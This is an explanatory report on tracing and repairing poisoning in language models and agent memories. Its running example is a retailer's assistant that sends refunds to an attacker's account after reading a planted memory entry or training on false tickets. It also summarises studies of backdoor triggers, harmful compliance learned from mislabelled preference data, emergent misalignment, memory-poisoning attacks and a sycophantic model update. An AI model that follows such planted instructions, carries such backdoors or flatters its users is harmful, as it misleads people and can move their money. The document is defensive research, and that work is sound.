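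### What the investigator needs

All of these methods require far more access than replaying a request does. Apart from FLForensics, which traces participants, they need the candidate training examples.

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Gradients and an approximate Hessian | The harmful output and its prompt |
| TracIn | Gradients at several checkpoints | The harmful output, its prompt and the learning rates |
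| Poison Forensics | Last-layer gradients and a copy to fine-tune | The exact input used in the attack |
| RepT | Hidden states and their gradients | The harmful output, its prompt and a small set of examples for choosing a layer |
| Concept Influence | Gradients, hidden states and an approximate Hessian | A direction for the trait |
| SimpleLoRIF | Gradients in the last four blocks | A set of harmful outputs |

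If the retailer fine-tuned an open model on its own computers, it can meet most of these requirements, but it may not have kept the intermediate checkpoints, which take up a lot of storage and seem unnecessary once training has finished. If it has the checkpoints and a log of the order in which the model saw the tickets, it could also use bisection first and then score fewer tickets.

If a vendor fine-tuned and hosts the model, the retailer has the tickets but can't calculate gradients or read hidden states, so the vendor would have to do the analysis. The retailer could instead fine-tune an open model on the same tickets and trace the behaviour in that model, but Reddy and colleagues' results with substitute models suggest that the ranking might be wrong. If the poison came from pretraining, only the original developer can search for the cause.

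## Does removing the identified examples remove the behaviour?

A ranked list of tickets shows only which ones may have caused the behaviour. To test it, the retailer can remove the top-ranked tickets, retrain the model from the same starting point and replay Monday's refund request. This takes far fewer training runs than leave-one-out testing because it removes all the top-ranked tickets at once.

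The test needs a control, because removing any data changes the model a little, and removing a lot can weaken everything it learned. The retailer should also train another model with the same number of tickets removed at random. If it removes 60 of its 6,000 tickets this way, on average fewer than one will be false. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, also kept the training examples in the same order in every run, so that reshuffling couldn't explain a difference.

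Suppose the original model sends the refund to the strange account in 80 per cent of replays. If the rate falls to 3 per cent for the model trained without the top-ranked tickets, but only to 78 per cent for the model trained without the random ones, the list contained the cause. If both models still misdirect about 78 per cent of refunds, the list may be wrong, the remaining false tickets may be enough to teach the behaviour, or the model may have learned it elsewhere.

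### A harmful behaviour that nobody planted

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) ran this test in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* on OLMo 2 7B, a smaller model from the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 family, which also has public intermediate checkpoints. Aranguri works at Goodfire, which develops tools for examining models' internal workings.

The behaviour appeared during preference training. Each training example has a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one, and training makes the accepted response more probable relative to the rejected one. The developers of OLMo 2 made 378,341 of these examples by collecting responses from 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them. For each prompt, they used the highest-graded response as the accepted one and chose the rejected one at random from the rest.

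Before preference training, the model refused requests such as one for a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused these requests on their own, but sometimes complied when they ended with a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words", which works much like a backdoor's trigger. Xiao and Aranguri tested 120 requests with such instructions, and 7.63 per cent of the responses were harmful, based on 100 responses to each request.

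To rank the training pairs, they built a *probe vector*, a direction like those that Concept Influence uses for traits. They found 150 prompts on which only the later model complied, and ran a harmful and a harmless response to each through the earlier model. If a(p, r) is the average hidden state at layer 20 while the model reads response r to prompt p, the probe vector is:

v = average of [ a(p, harmful response) − a(p, harmless response) ]

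Each training pair gets a similar vector:

d = a(p, accepted response) − a(p, rejected response)

A pair's score is the cosine similarity of v and d, which is high when preferring the accepted response would push the model towards harmful compliance. As a check, Xiao and Aranguri added the probe vector to the earlier model's hidden states. Compliance rose from 0 to 29 per cent on harmful requests with a formatting instruction, but hardly changed on requests without one.

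They then removed the top-ranked pairs, or switched their accepted and rejected labels, and repeated the preference training each time. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after each retraining. With the unchanged data, it was 7.63 per cent.

| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 switched | 12,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
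| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Language model as judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs cut the harmful rate by 63 per cent, and switching their labels cut it by 78 per cent. Random removal cut it by only 13 per cent, so the probe's top-ranked pairs clearly included some that contributed to the behaviour. But 30,000 pairs are 8 per cent of the dataset, and an investigator may want to keep as much data as possible. For that purpose the judge and the gradient method are better choices, since both did better than the probe when only 3,000 pairs were removed. Results from the three random removals differ by up to 1.5 points, so small differences in the table may be noise.

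Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 doesn't include building the probe, which began with 8,000 candidate prompts. Two models each gave 100 responses to every prompt with a formatting instruction and 100 without it, and a language model had to score all 3.2 million responses. None of the three figures includes the cost of retraining.

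### Why switching the labels did better

Goodfire's web version of the study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, describes the five highest-ranked pairs. In each, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected response refused. One request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. Removing such a pair only stops it from training the model to comply, whereas switching its labels trains the model to refuse.

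Switching worked poorly on smaller numbers of pairs. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs enough corrected pairs to outweigh the wrong ones that remain. With 12,000 pairs, switching the pairs the probe chose did worse than switching random ones.

Part of the 78 per cent fall probably came from undoing some of the preference training in general. Switching the labels of 30,000 random pairs trains the model to prefer many responses that GPT-4o graded lower. This lowered the harmful rate to 4.96 per cent, which is 45 per cent of the fall achieved using the probe. Switching 30,000 labels also lowered the model's score on a maths benchmark from 72.5 to about 68 per cent, whichever ranking was used to select them. Compared with its own random control, switching lowered the harmful rate by 3.3 percentage points and removal by 3.8, and removal left the maths score unchanged.

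Xiao and Aranguri also traced the top-ranked pairs back to the language models that had written the accepted responses. When they removed all data from the four most over-represented models, the harmful rate fell to 2.33 per cent. A variant of the probe identified a different four, and removing their data lowered the rate to 1.17 per cent, with no loss in maths. They don't report a comparison with removing data from four random models, but the result suggests that recording where examples came from can help even when the ranking of individual examples is imprecise, much as RAGtrap's records did for documents.

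### Behaviours that survived filtering

Rosser and Lee reached a much less hopeful result in a 2026 Alignment Forum post, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They trained an adapter for OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, a 1 per cent sample of its developer's fine-tuning data, and studied seven behaviours:

- using bold and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
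- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning politically liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

They ranked the examples using influence functions, probes, comparisons of hidden states based on Goodfire's method, and a language model that read every example. They removed the top 10 per cent, then the top 25 per cent, and retrained. For most of the behaviours, this generally worked no better than removing random examples. Removing the top 10 per cent didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often, even though only about 0.2 per cent of the examples paired "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern".

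Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest did reduce it. A model trained only on coding problems didn't learn to refuse, but it did when Rosser and Lee added the highest-ranked refusal examples to its training data.

The model retrained for the ethical frameworks probe, which also seemed to succeed at first, had barely learned to act as an assistant. It scored like the original model on all the other behaviours too.

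To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. This mixture produced emergent misalignment. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Ranking method | Risky finance examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
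| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Hidden states | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Removing examples at random took out half the bad ones but left three-quarters of the misbehaviour. Influence functions removed more bad examples than comparing hidden states did, yet left twice as much misbehaviour, so counting the bad examples removed is a poor substitute for retraining and testing. Like Kowal and colleagues' datasets, this control is an easy test because half the data was bad. Knowing how many examples to remove also made the researchers' task easier.

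Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for their main result. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through faint signals in nearly all the data. Or the model may have learned them in earlier training, and fine-tuning may only bring them out as part of an assistant's general character. They lean towards the second explanation. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviours, although bold formatting and the remarks about feelings were weaker. The model had also seen conversations and worked reasoning in *mid-training*, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

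### Objections to the filtering study

Some readers disputed the post's title, and one called it mildly misleading. An author replied that they had associated "data filtering" with post-training, and agreed that the work isn't relevant to pretraining. Filtering harmful text out of pretraining data is a different intervention, and these experiments don't show whether it works.

The strongest objection was to the experiment on bold text. Rosser and Lee report that after they removed the bold markers from their training data, the retrained model used bold just as often. Another commenter thought they had changed only the coding data, and found in a quick replication that removing bold from the right data did reduce its use. In that replication, the original model already used bold in 69 per cent of its answers, compared with 29 per cent in the post. The commenter warned that the replication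 could be wrong in subtle ways, and asked for the code. If the higher figure is right, it weakens this experiment but supports the idea that much of the behaviour was there before fine-tuning.

O'Brien, who works on pretraining for safety, commented that much of the mid-training data resembles the later fine-tuning data. If so, removing fine-tuning examples leaves similar examples in the earlier training data. An author agreed and said they had repeated key experiments from a checkpoint saved before mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better from that checkpoint, particularly for remarks about feelings, but still less well than they had expected.

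The fine-tuning was also weak. The adapted model gave a usable assistant response only 49 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the developer's fully trained version. Filtering might work differently on a model that had learned more from its fine-tuning data.

### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

Luo and colleagues asked whether removal fails because the ranking is wrong or because removal is a weak intervention. They used influence functions to select 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning data for each of four models, and mainly studied whether the models declined to answer questions with no known answer. Deleting the selected examples, or doubling their weight, had small and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples changed the behaviour much more, and in the intended direction.

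They found a similar pattern in how OLMo 2 7B refuses harmful requests. The table gives safety scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with higher scores being safer. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change | Examples ranked as most supportive of refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite them to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite them to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

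Deleting the highest-ranked examples did slightly less damage than deleting random ones, which suggests they were not responsible for the model's refusals. Rewriting them to comply halved the score, so the ranking did find examples that have a large effect when changed. Rewriting them to refuse also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Rewriting tickets is useful for repairing the model, but it gives weaker evidence of the cause than removing them. A rewritten ticket teaches the model something new, which could suppress a behaviour the original ticket didn't cause. Switching labels has the same problem. A retailer that wants to know which tickets caused the harm should remove them, even if it later corrects them and puts them back.

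These results may differ from Rosser and Lee's success in filtering out refusal because Luo and colleagues removed a much smaller share of the data and chose it with influence functions, which also did poorly in Rosser and Lee's control.

### Adding the suspects instead of removing them

Removing a suspect document from pretraining data would require repeating the pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) instead trained finished models on suspect documents to see whether the behaviour appeared. To find these documents, they identified features in four models' hidden states that emergent misalignment strengthens, such as one for a harmful "jailbroken" character. They searched a million web pages for those that activated the features most strongly. Many of these pages were about villains, domination or manipulation.

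Fine-tuning on these human-written pages, reformatted as answers to prompts, didn't reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.58 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new prompts and responses based on the same pages, the misalignment rate rose to 10.42 per cent, with fewer than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Pairs based on random pages produced a rate of 3.96 per cent in the same model, so the content of the pages contributed to misalignment but wasn't enough by itself to cause it reliably.

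Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may link the assistant role to a character the model has already learned. This resembles Rosser and Lee's second explanation. But the web pages came from a public substitute for the models' undisclosed pretraining data, and the team lacked the resources to test removing them from pretraining. A page that strongly activates a feature may have had no part in creating it.

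### Concentrated and widespread causes

The studies' results probably differ because removal works when a small, identifiable part of the data causes the behaviour, and fails when many other examples can produce it too. OLMo 2's harmful compliance depended on a limited group of wrongly labelled pairs, and the risky financial advice came from a single dataset. Examples throughout fine-tuning and mid-training may teach an assistant to present both sides, so the examples left after removal bring the habit back. This is an interpretation, because none of the studies varied how widely the cause was spread through the data while keeping the behaviour the same.

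Deliberate poison is often narrow, which makes removal more likely to work. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a test where researchers added mentions of goblins to some of the preferred responses in a dataset. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its responses, even on unrelated subjects. Goodfire's tools found the planted data and removed its effect. They only partly fixed two unplanned behaviours: inventing web links and flattering users who asked nonsensical questions about physics.

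The retailer's false tickets are narrow in the same way. The model's earlier training should not have taught it the strange account number, so removing all sixty tickets should end the harm. Removing only forty might not, because an attacker can plant more examples than the attack needs. If the harm continues, the retailer can remove a larger batch and compare the effect with that of removing a random batch of the same size.

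An attacker could also make the poison hard to recognise. One commenter on Rosser and Lee's post described an earlier experiment in which a hidden preference, such as one for Catholicism, survived the removal of every sample that seemed likely to teach it. One of the post's authors suspected that an expert would find a slight bias towards Catholicism in every document. If so, no ranking could separate a few poisoned examples from the rest, and the retailer would do better to discard everything from the same source.

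## How is a poisoned document store or agent memory repaired?

Suppose the retailer has traced its misdirected refunds to one memory entry, which gives the refund account as 4471. The assistant saved this entry from an e-mail three weeks before the first bad refund. The retailer can repair the memory in four ways, listed here in increasing order of how much they discard.

| Repair | What the retailer loses | What can go wrong |
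|---|---|---|
| Delete the entry | One memory | Summaries and notes based on the entry still give account 4471 |
| Delete the entry and its descendants | Everything the assistant wrote from the entry, including useful facts | An incomplete provenance record leaves some descendants in place |
| Restore a snapshot | Every memory saved since the snapshot | The snapshot may already contain the entry |
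| Wipe the memory | Everything | The assistant forgets every customer and may save the same instruction again |

The same options apply to a document store. Wiping it usually does less damage than wiping the assistant's memory, because the retailer can reload the genuine documents from the originals, while the memories may exist nowhere else.

### What deleting one entry leaves behind

The assistant has used the entry for a month. Its summary of that first day mentions the new account. It later used the summary to update its profile of the finance team, and it saved the note about sending fourteen refunds to 4471 "as usual". The memory system has also computed an embedding of each of these items for search. If the retailer deletes only the original entry, a search for the refund account can return the profile or the note instead.

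Most measurements of this problem come from privacy research, where a user asks an agent to forget something. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), an agent sees a secret code and writes memories that include it, and then the source record is deleted. The code can still be readable in a summary during a later session. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) compares five kinds of deletion. The narrowest removes the raw text but leaves the old embeddings and the summaries.

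In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted secrets in long conversations and had language models write memories from them. They encrypted each item under its own key, then destroyed the key of each message that contained a secret. An attacker with all the files and remaining keys could still recover 67 of 71 secrets when the largest model had written the memories. They also found that mem0, an open-source memory system, saves the old text of a deleted memory in a history table.

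Poisoned text does harm only if the assistant reads it, so a copy left in a history table or a backup is harmless until somebody restores it. Summaries and profiles that contain the poison are more dangerous because the assistant retrieves them in ordinary use. Deleting data for privacy is different because any readable copy left behind is a failure.

A quick check after deletion can also mislead. In *MemCut* (2026), the assistant recovered a private fact 12 to 50 percentage points less often after the messages that disclosed it, and anything derived from them, were deleted. But a model that read the relevant surviving records directly could still infer the fact 85 to 99 per cent of the time. Much of the evidence was in other conversations. An account number is harder to infer from scattered clues, but the attacker may have sent it in more than one e-mail.

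### Deleting the descendants

To delete the descendants, the memory system needs a rule for deciding which items a new memory came from. Ameur and colleagues use a cautious one, which counts everything the model could see when it wrote the memory. This rule misses nothing, but it can delete a lot. If each source has a probability *p* of being deleted, a memory written from *f* sources survives with probability:

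(1 − p)^f

With *p* at 1 per cent, a memory written from four messages has a 96 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 27 per cent for one written from 130 messages. The measured results were similar. Forgetting 1 per cent of the messages erased 73.0 per cent of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but 3.8 per cent when it wrote from four messages at a time. The agent also answered questions better with memories written from fewer messages. A retailer that has its assistant write many small memories would therefore lose much less in a repair.

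A narrower rule counts only the few texts that most resemble the new memory. It deletes less, but it can miss the text that supplied the account number.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, instead trace all the descendants of the poisoned entry and then keep those that also have a clean source. This saves a note that cites both the poisoned entry and a genuine document. But it also keeps content that the clean source only partly supports. For example, a plan that sets a destination and a budget is kept even if its clean source mentions only the destination. Similarly, a summary could keep account 4471 because the summary's refund deadline came from the real policy.

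On 150 test cases, this method corrected the failed answer 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 77.3 per cent for a language model that judged what to repair. It kept all the harmless memories and made 41.8 per cent fewer model calls. However, when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure came back in 26.6 per cent of cases, compared with 12.1 per cent for the judge. Wang and colleagues explain the higher recurrence as a trade-off for recomputing less than the judge does. For an operator who wants the refunds to stay correct, the recurrence rate matters more than how often the first answer is corrected.

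### Restoring a snapshot

Restoring a snapshot doesn't require a list of descendants, but the snapshot has to predate the poison. The last snapshot before the first bad refund is too recent, because the poisoned entry had already been in memory for three weeks by then. The retailer has to restore one from before the e-mail arrived, which loses a month of memories.

*ElephantAgent* (2026) reports a test of this kind of recovery. An attack injected instructions into the agent's context. The language model GPT-6 Astra then read the agent's verified history and identified the step where they entered, and the system restored the latest checkpoint from before that step (a saved agent state, not model weights). All 10 recoveries succeeded, but the system only had to return to step 2 of a short run, so it had little work to lose.

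An operator can recover some of the lost work by replaying it. The method in *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) restores the last checkpoint before the unwanted item first appeared, then repeats every later step with that item removed from what the agent observes. The number of model calls grows with the number of steps since the item arrived, so replaying a month of the retailer's e-mails could take a great many.

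Wiping the memory removes the need to search for descendants of the poisoned entries, but it also destroys what the agent has learned. *memorywire* (2026) scores recovery by combining the share of poison removed with the share of useful memory kept, then multiplying the result by a measure of how well the memory resists the poison's return. Doing nothing and wiping everything both score zero. In a test with 30 poisoned entries, keeping a provenance record for each entry helped recovery more than anything else measured. Detectors that looked for suspicious text scored only 0.036, because the poison consisted of plausible false statements.

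Some entries contained a malicious instruction inside an otherwise genuine memory from a trusted source. No automatic method removed the instruction without also destroying the genuine fact, so *memorywire* sets these entries aside for a person to review.

### Selective revocation and replay

Uyar (2026), in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, tries to keep as much as a rollback does while repeating less work. The method has five steps:

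1. The system gives an ID to every user message, tool result, memory entry and summary, and records which earlier items each one came from. These links form a graph.
2. After an attack, the investigator names the suspects, such as the e-mail that mentioned account 4471.
3. The system follows the links to every memory and summary that descends from a suspect, and revokes them so that the agent can no longer use them.
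4. It repeats only the writes that produced the revoked items, leaving out the revoked inputs or replacing them with clean versions.
5. If it can't clean the inputs to a write, it restores an earlier checkpoint and replays everything after it.

Suppose the assistant summarised forty e-mails, including the poisoned one. The system revokes the summary and has the model rewrite it from the other thirty-nine. But suppose the poisoned entry later led the assistant to look up the payment history of account 4471 and write a memory from the result. Repeating only that write would still use the payment history, which the assistant would never have looked up without the poisoned entry, so the system has to roll back.

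Uyar tested the method on an agent that could only search and read local files. Each test had four sessions: the attack, some ordinary work, a task that the poison should affect, and a task that depends on a harmless remembered fact. The results below are for attacks that openly instructed the agent to behave differently. Retention is the agent's accuracy on the final task.

| Method | Attack still succeeds | Retention | Model calls, retrieval memory | Model calls, rolling summaries |
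|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Always | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the suspects | Never | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wipe everything | Never | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Revoke without replay | Never | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback | Never | 0.75 | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | Never | 0.75 | 9 | 17 |

With retrieval memory, where the agent saves separate entries and searches them, rollback and selective replay both ended the attack and kept the same amount of useful memory. Selective replay needed 9 model calls after detection, and rollback needed 17. The agent made 8 calls even without a repair, probably for the later tasks, so the repair itself likely took 1 call with selective replay and 9 with rollback.

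Revoking without replay kept nothing, so the benefit came from rewriting the revoked memories. Deleting the suspect memories also ended every attack, but Uyar describes this kind of baseline as discarding all the memory carried forward. The test therefore doesn't measure what happens when an operator deletes one entry and leaves its summaries in place.

Ameur and colleagues' results suggest that selective replay saves nothing with rolling summaries, where the agent keeps updating a single summary, because it always falls back to rollback. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so once poison enters, every later summary is derived from a poisoned one.

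These comparisons used fixed rules in place of a real language model so that anyone could reproduce them exactly. Uyar also ran two of the retrieval cases with a real model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The attack succeeded in all six runs without repair and in none of the six with selective replay, and the agent kept the useful fact each time. In one case, a poisoned note directed a travel assistant to a restricted file about reimbursements. After the system revoked four items and repeated two writes, the assistant used the public travel policy again.

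The six successful repairs come from only two scenarios, and the true failure rate could still be as high as 39 per cent. The paper is self-published. Uyar reports that live runs with summaries were less stable, and that hidden attacks persisted too weakly, even without repair, to be a useful test.

### When replay removes all the poison's influence

Uyar offers a proposition that the repaired memory no longer depends on the suspects at all. It makes four assumptions:

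- Everything that carries over between sessions does so through items that the system records.
- The links between those items are complete.
- The list of suspects includes every item that was really compromised, though it may include innocent ones too.
- Repeating a write with the same clean inputs always produces the same result.

Revoking the descendants removes every recorded path from the suspects to future memory, and the repeated writes use only clean inputs. But the assumptions behind this argument are hard to meet. The retailer's assistant may have saved 4471 in the payment system, which the memory graph doesn't cover. Its memory system may not record which entries the model read before writing a new one. If the attacker sent two e-mails and the retailer finds only one, the other remains in use. In Uyar's tests, the investigator received the suspects in advance, usually a single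 malicious file.

The last assumption may be stronger than necessary. Ameur and colleagues prove a similar result for a model that samples its outputs randomly, provided the system counts every input to the model as a source. A random replay with clean inputs may produce a worse summary than before, but it can't bring back an account number that is absent from those inputs unless the model has memorized it.

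### How often agents repair their own memory

MemSecBench, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues in which malicious content persisted in 84.2 per cent of cases, sets a harder task because the agent must also find the poison. After each successful poisoning, the researchers ask the agent to do a general security check by comparing its memories with the authoritative files in its workspace, and to correct or delete only what is unsafe. The request doesn't identify the bad memory and forbids clearing the whole store.

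A repair has to meet two criteria. The final memory must not contain the malicious content as an instruction the agent could act on, although a corrected or clearly cancelled version may remain. It must also preserve at least the meaning of every required harmless memory, so wiping the store meets only the first criterion.

Agents removed the poison in 86.3 per cent of the poisoned cases and kept all the harmless memories in 62.5 per cent. They did both in 56.1 per cent. In another 30.2 per cent, they removed the poison but lost some harmless memories, so they failed more often by losing harmless memories than by leaving poison behind.

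The table gives the percentage of poisoned cases in which the repair met both criteria. OpenClaw and Hermes are the agent programs, each run with three models. Native memory means each program's own files, and the other three systems are add-ons.

| Memory system | OpenClaw: DeepSeek | OpenClaw: MiniMax | OpenClaw: GPT-5.5 | Hermes: DeepSeek | Hermes: MiniMax | Hermes: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
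| Native | 46 | 70 | 88 | 37 | 47 | 51 |
| Mem0 | 35 | 65 | 86 | 32 | 60 | 62 |
| Mem0-Graph | 39 | 56 | 87 | 32 | 55 | 35 |
| A-MEM | 88 | 89 | 93 | 21 | 49 | 24 |

A-MEM, which links structured notes, had the best results with OpenClaw and the worst average with Hermes. The retailer would therefore have to test the whole combination of program, memory system and model, rather than choose a memory system by name and expect reliable repairs. The benchmark doesn't show what causes the difference, because each memory system came with its own storage settings, search method and connecting software.

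Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination, and their percentages cover only the cases where poisoning succeeded, which differ between combinations. A language model judged the results and agreed with two human annotators about 91 per cent of the time. These limitations mean that differences of a few percentage points tell us little, but they don't explain a gap as large as A-MEM's.

### Weakening memories instead of deleting them

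Deleting a memory by mistake can destroy the only copy of a useful fact. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes DREAM, a method based loosely on research into human forgetting. DREAM makes suspect memories less likely to be retrieved instead of deleting them. It gives each memory a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and ranks memories by *w* multiplied by their similarity to the request.

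Between tasks, DREAM adds random noise to every memory's embedding and calculates how stable the embedding is. It treats memories well below the average as suspects and reduces their weights repeatedly:

new w = w × e^(−λ), where λ = λ₀ × (1 + k × s) × (1 − c)

Here *s* is a suspicion score that builds up over several rounds, and *c* is higher for memories that have often helped with successful tasks. The constants λ₀ and *k* set how fast a memory's weight falls, and were 0.4 and 10 in the main test on a medical-records agent. If the entry for account 4471 has a suspicion score of 0.2 and no record of helping with successful tasks, λ is 1.2 and the entry's weight falls from 1 to 0.30 in one round. If its similarity to a refund request is 0.9, its ranking score falls to 0.27, below a genuine policy that scores 0.8.

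With GPT-5.4-mini as the model, DREAM reduced the success rate of a backdoor attack on that agent from 100 to 2.1 per cent and raised accuracy on ordinary questions from 70.8 to 85.0 per cent. It reduced the success rate of MINJA, the attack used to test *MemAudit*, from 90.7 to 1.6 per cent. On a general question-answering task, DREAM reduced MINJA's success rate only to 12 per cent, while asking a language model to filter the retrieved memories stopped the attack completely.

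These results are worryingly sensitive to the settings. On the medical-records agent, the attack succeeded at most 4 per cent of the time when λ₀ was between 0.1 and 0.6, about 99 per cent of the time at 0.7 and 0.8, and almost never at 0.9. Liu and colleagues also used different settings for the two agents. An operator would struggle to find good values without a set of known attacks to test them on.

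It's also unclear why the noise test should detect poison. DREAM adds up three measures of stability, but the third is calculated from the first and so provides no new information. The first measures how far the noise turns the embedding. Noise that is equally strong in every direction turns all embeddings of the same length by the same amount on average, whatever they mean. The second also depends on how close a memory is to the store's average. An entry with a false account number could easily resemble a true one on both measures. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the test could design memories to pass it, though they consider this difficult in practice.

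The usefulness score could even keep the poisoned entry in memory longer. For nine days, each misdirected refund would have looked like a completed task, raising the entry's *c* and slowing its decay.

The more basic objection is that the content stays in the store. By Chen and colleagues' criteria, ranking a malicious memory lower isn't a repair if the agent could still act on it. A keyword search that ignores the weights could return it, and so could a new memory system that imports the old entries without their weights. But the retailer can easily restore the weight if the memory turns out to be genuine, so weakening is a reasonable temporary measure during an investigation. Wang and colleagues' quarantine is safer because it keeps suspect memories for auditing but excludes them from retrieval.

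### What a repaired memory doesn't fix

Changing the stored data can't recover money the assistant has already sent. Uyar excludes past outputs and outside effects from the method's scope, and Wang and colleagues say their rollback can't undo an irreversible action. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes internal state, which a system can reconstruct, from external effects, which need compensation. The retailer has to ask the bank to recall the payments, and it still owes the customers their refunds. It must also keep the dummy payment system connected during any replay.

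A repaired memory can also be poisoned again by the same route. If the original e-mail is still in the inbox, the assistant may read it again and save account 4471 to the clean memory. *ElephantAgent* has a similar gap, because its protected state doesn't include the files in the agent's workspace. Somebody who changes one of those files can pass the same instructions to the agent when it next reads the file. Before putting the repaired memory back into use, the retailer therefore has to remove the e-mail and stop the assistant from saving payment details that arrive from outside.

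## How does recovering a poisoned model differ from repairing poisoned stored data?

If the retailer deletes a poisoned PDF from its document store, the assistant can't retrieve it for the next refund request. But deleting a false ticket from the fine-tuning data doesn't change what the assistant does, because training has already used the ticket to adjust the weights. The retailer has to replace or change the weights.

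| | Poisoned stored data | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the poison sits | Documents, memories and whatever the assistant wrote from them | The main weights or an adapter |
| What deleting the source achieves | The assistant can no longer retrieve that item | The next training run will leave out that example, but the current model stays the same |
| Cost | Low for deleting items, higher for replaying old sessions | Low for detaching an adapter, up to the full cost of the original training for poison from pretraining |
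| What is lost | Useful documents or memories removed with the poison | Whatever the model learned after the restored checkpoint, until the retailer repeats that training |
| What may remain | Summaries and notes that repeat the poison, or the e-mail it came from | Undetected poison in the training data, and other models trained on this model's outputs |

A poisoned adapter is the easiest case, because the retailer can detach it and then only has to train another on vetted tickets or do without whatever the old one added to the model.

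### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A model rollback replaces the current weights with an earlier checkpoint. Like a memory snapshot, the checkpoint has to predate the poison. Suppose the retailer updates its model at the end of every month by training the previous month's weights on new tickets. The false tickets arrive in March, but their trigger is the code of a product that goes on sale in June. The assistant misdirects its first refund in June, and the clerk notices nine days later. May's checkpoint predates that refund and would pass any test that didn't include the product code, but it already contains the backdoor. The retailer has to return to February's checkpoint, the last one saved before the model trained on the false tickets.

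The retailer then has to remove the false tickets from March's batch and repeat the training for March, April and May. April's and May's tickets were genuine, but the training on them started from poisoned weights. While it retrains, the retailer can run February's model, which hasn't been trained on the last three months of cases.

Rollback saves much less if the retailer fine-tuned its model in a single run. If the sixty false tickets are scattered at random among 6,000, the first one comes up after about 98 tickets on average. With 64 evenly spaced checkpoints, even the earliest has only about a 39 per cent chance of predating all the false tickets, so the retailer might as well start again from the base model.

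Poison in pretraining data takes far more work to undo. Pretraining uses nearly all of a model's training data, so a developer that has to return to an early pretraining checkpoint must repeat most of the training. A company that downloaded or rents the model can't do this and would have to switch to another model.

Testing old checkpoints for the harmful behaviour, as bisection does, won't reliably show which ones predate the poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 4-billion-parameter model's pretraining data. The attack success rate was still low at the end of pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format that the finished agent would use. Fine-tuning on clean data taught it the format, and the rate rose to 92.0 per cent. It was 92.7 per cent after two more stages of clean training. These figures are high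 partly because the researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any produced the malicious command.

An operator who tested the pretrained checkpoint might therefore conclude that it was safe, repeat the clean fine-tuning and recreate the backdoor. A log of the data the model had trained on by each checkpoint is a better guide to that checkpoint's safety than its behaviour.

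### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. This is the best-documented rollback of a widely used model, though it didn't involve poison. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early use had made it clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

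The two repairs correspond to the two columns of the table. The system prompt is text that the model reads at run time, so OpenAI could change it quickly. That reduced much of the harm, but the tendency to flatter remained in the weights until the rollback replaced them.

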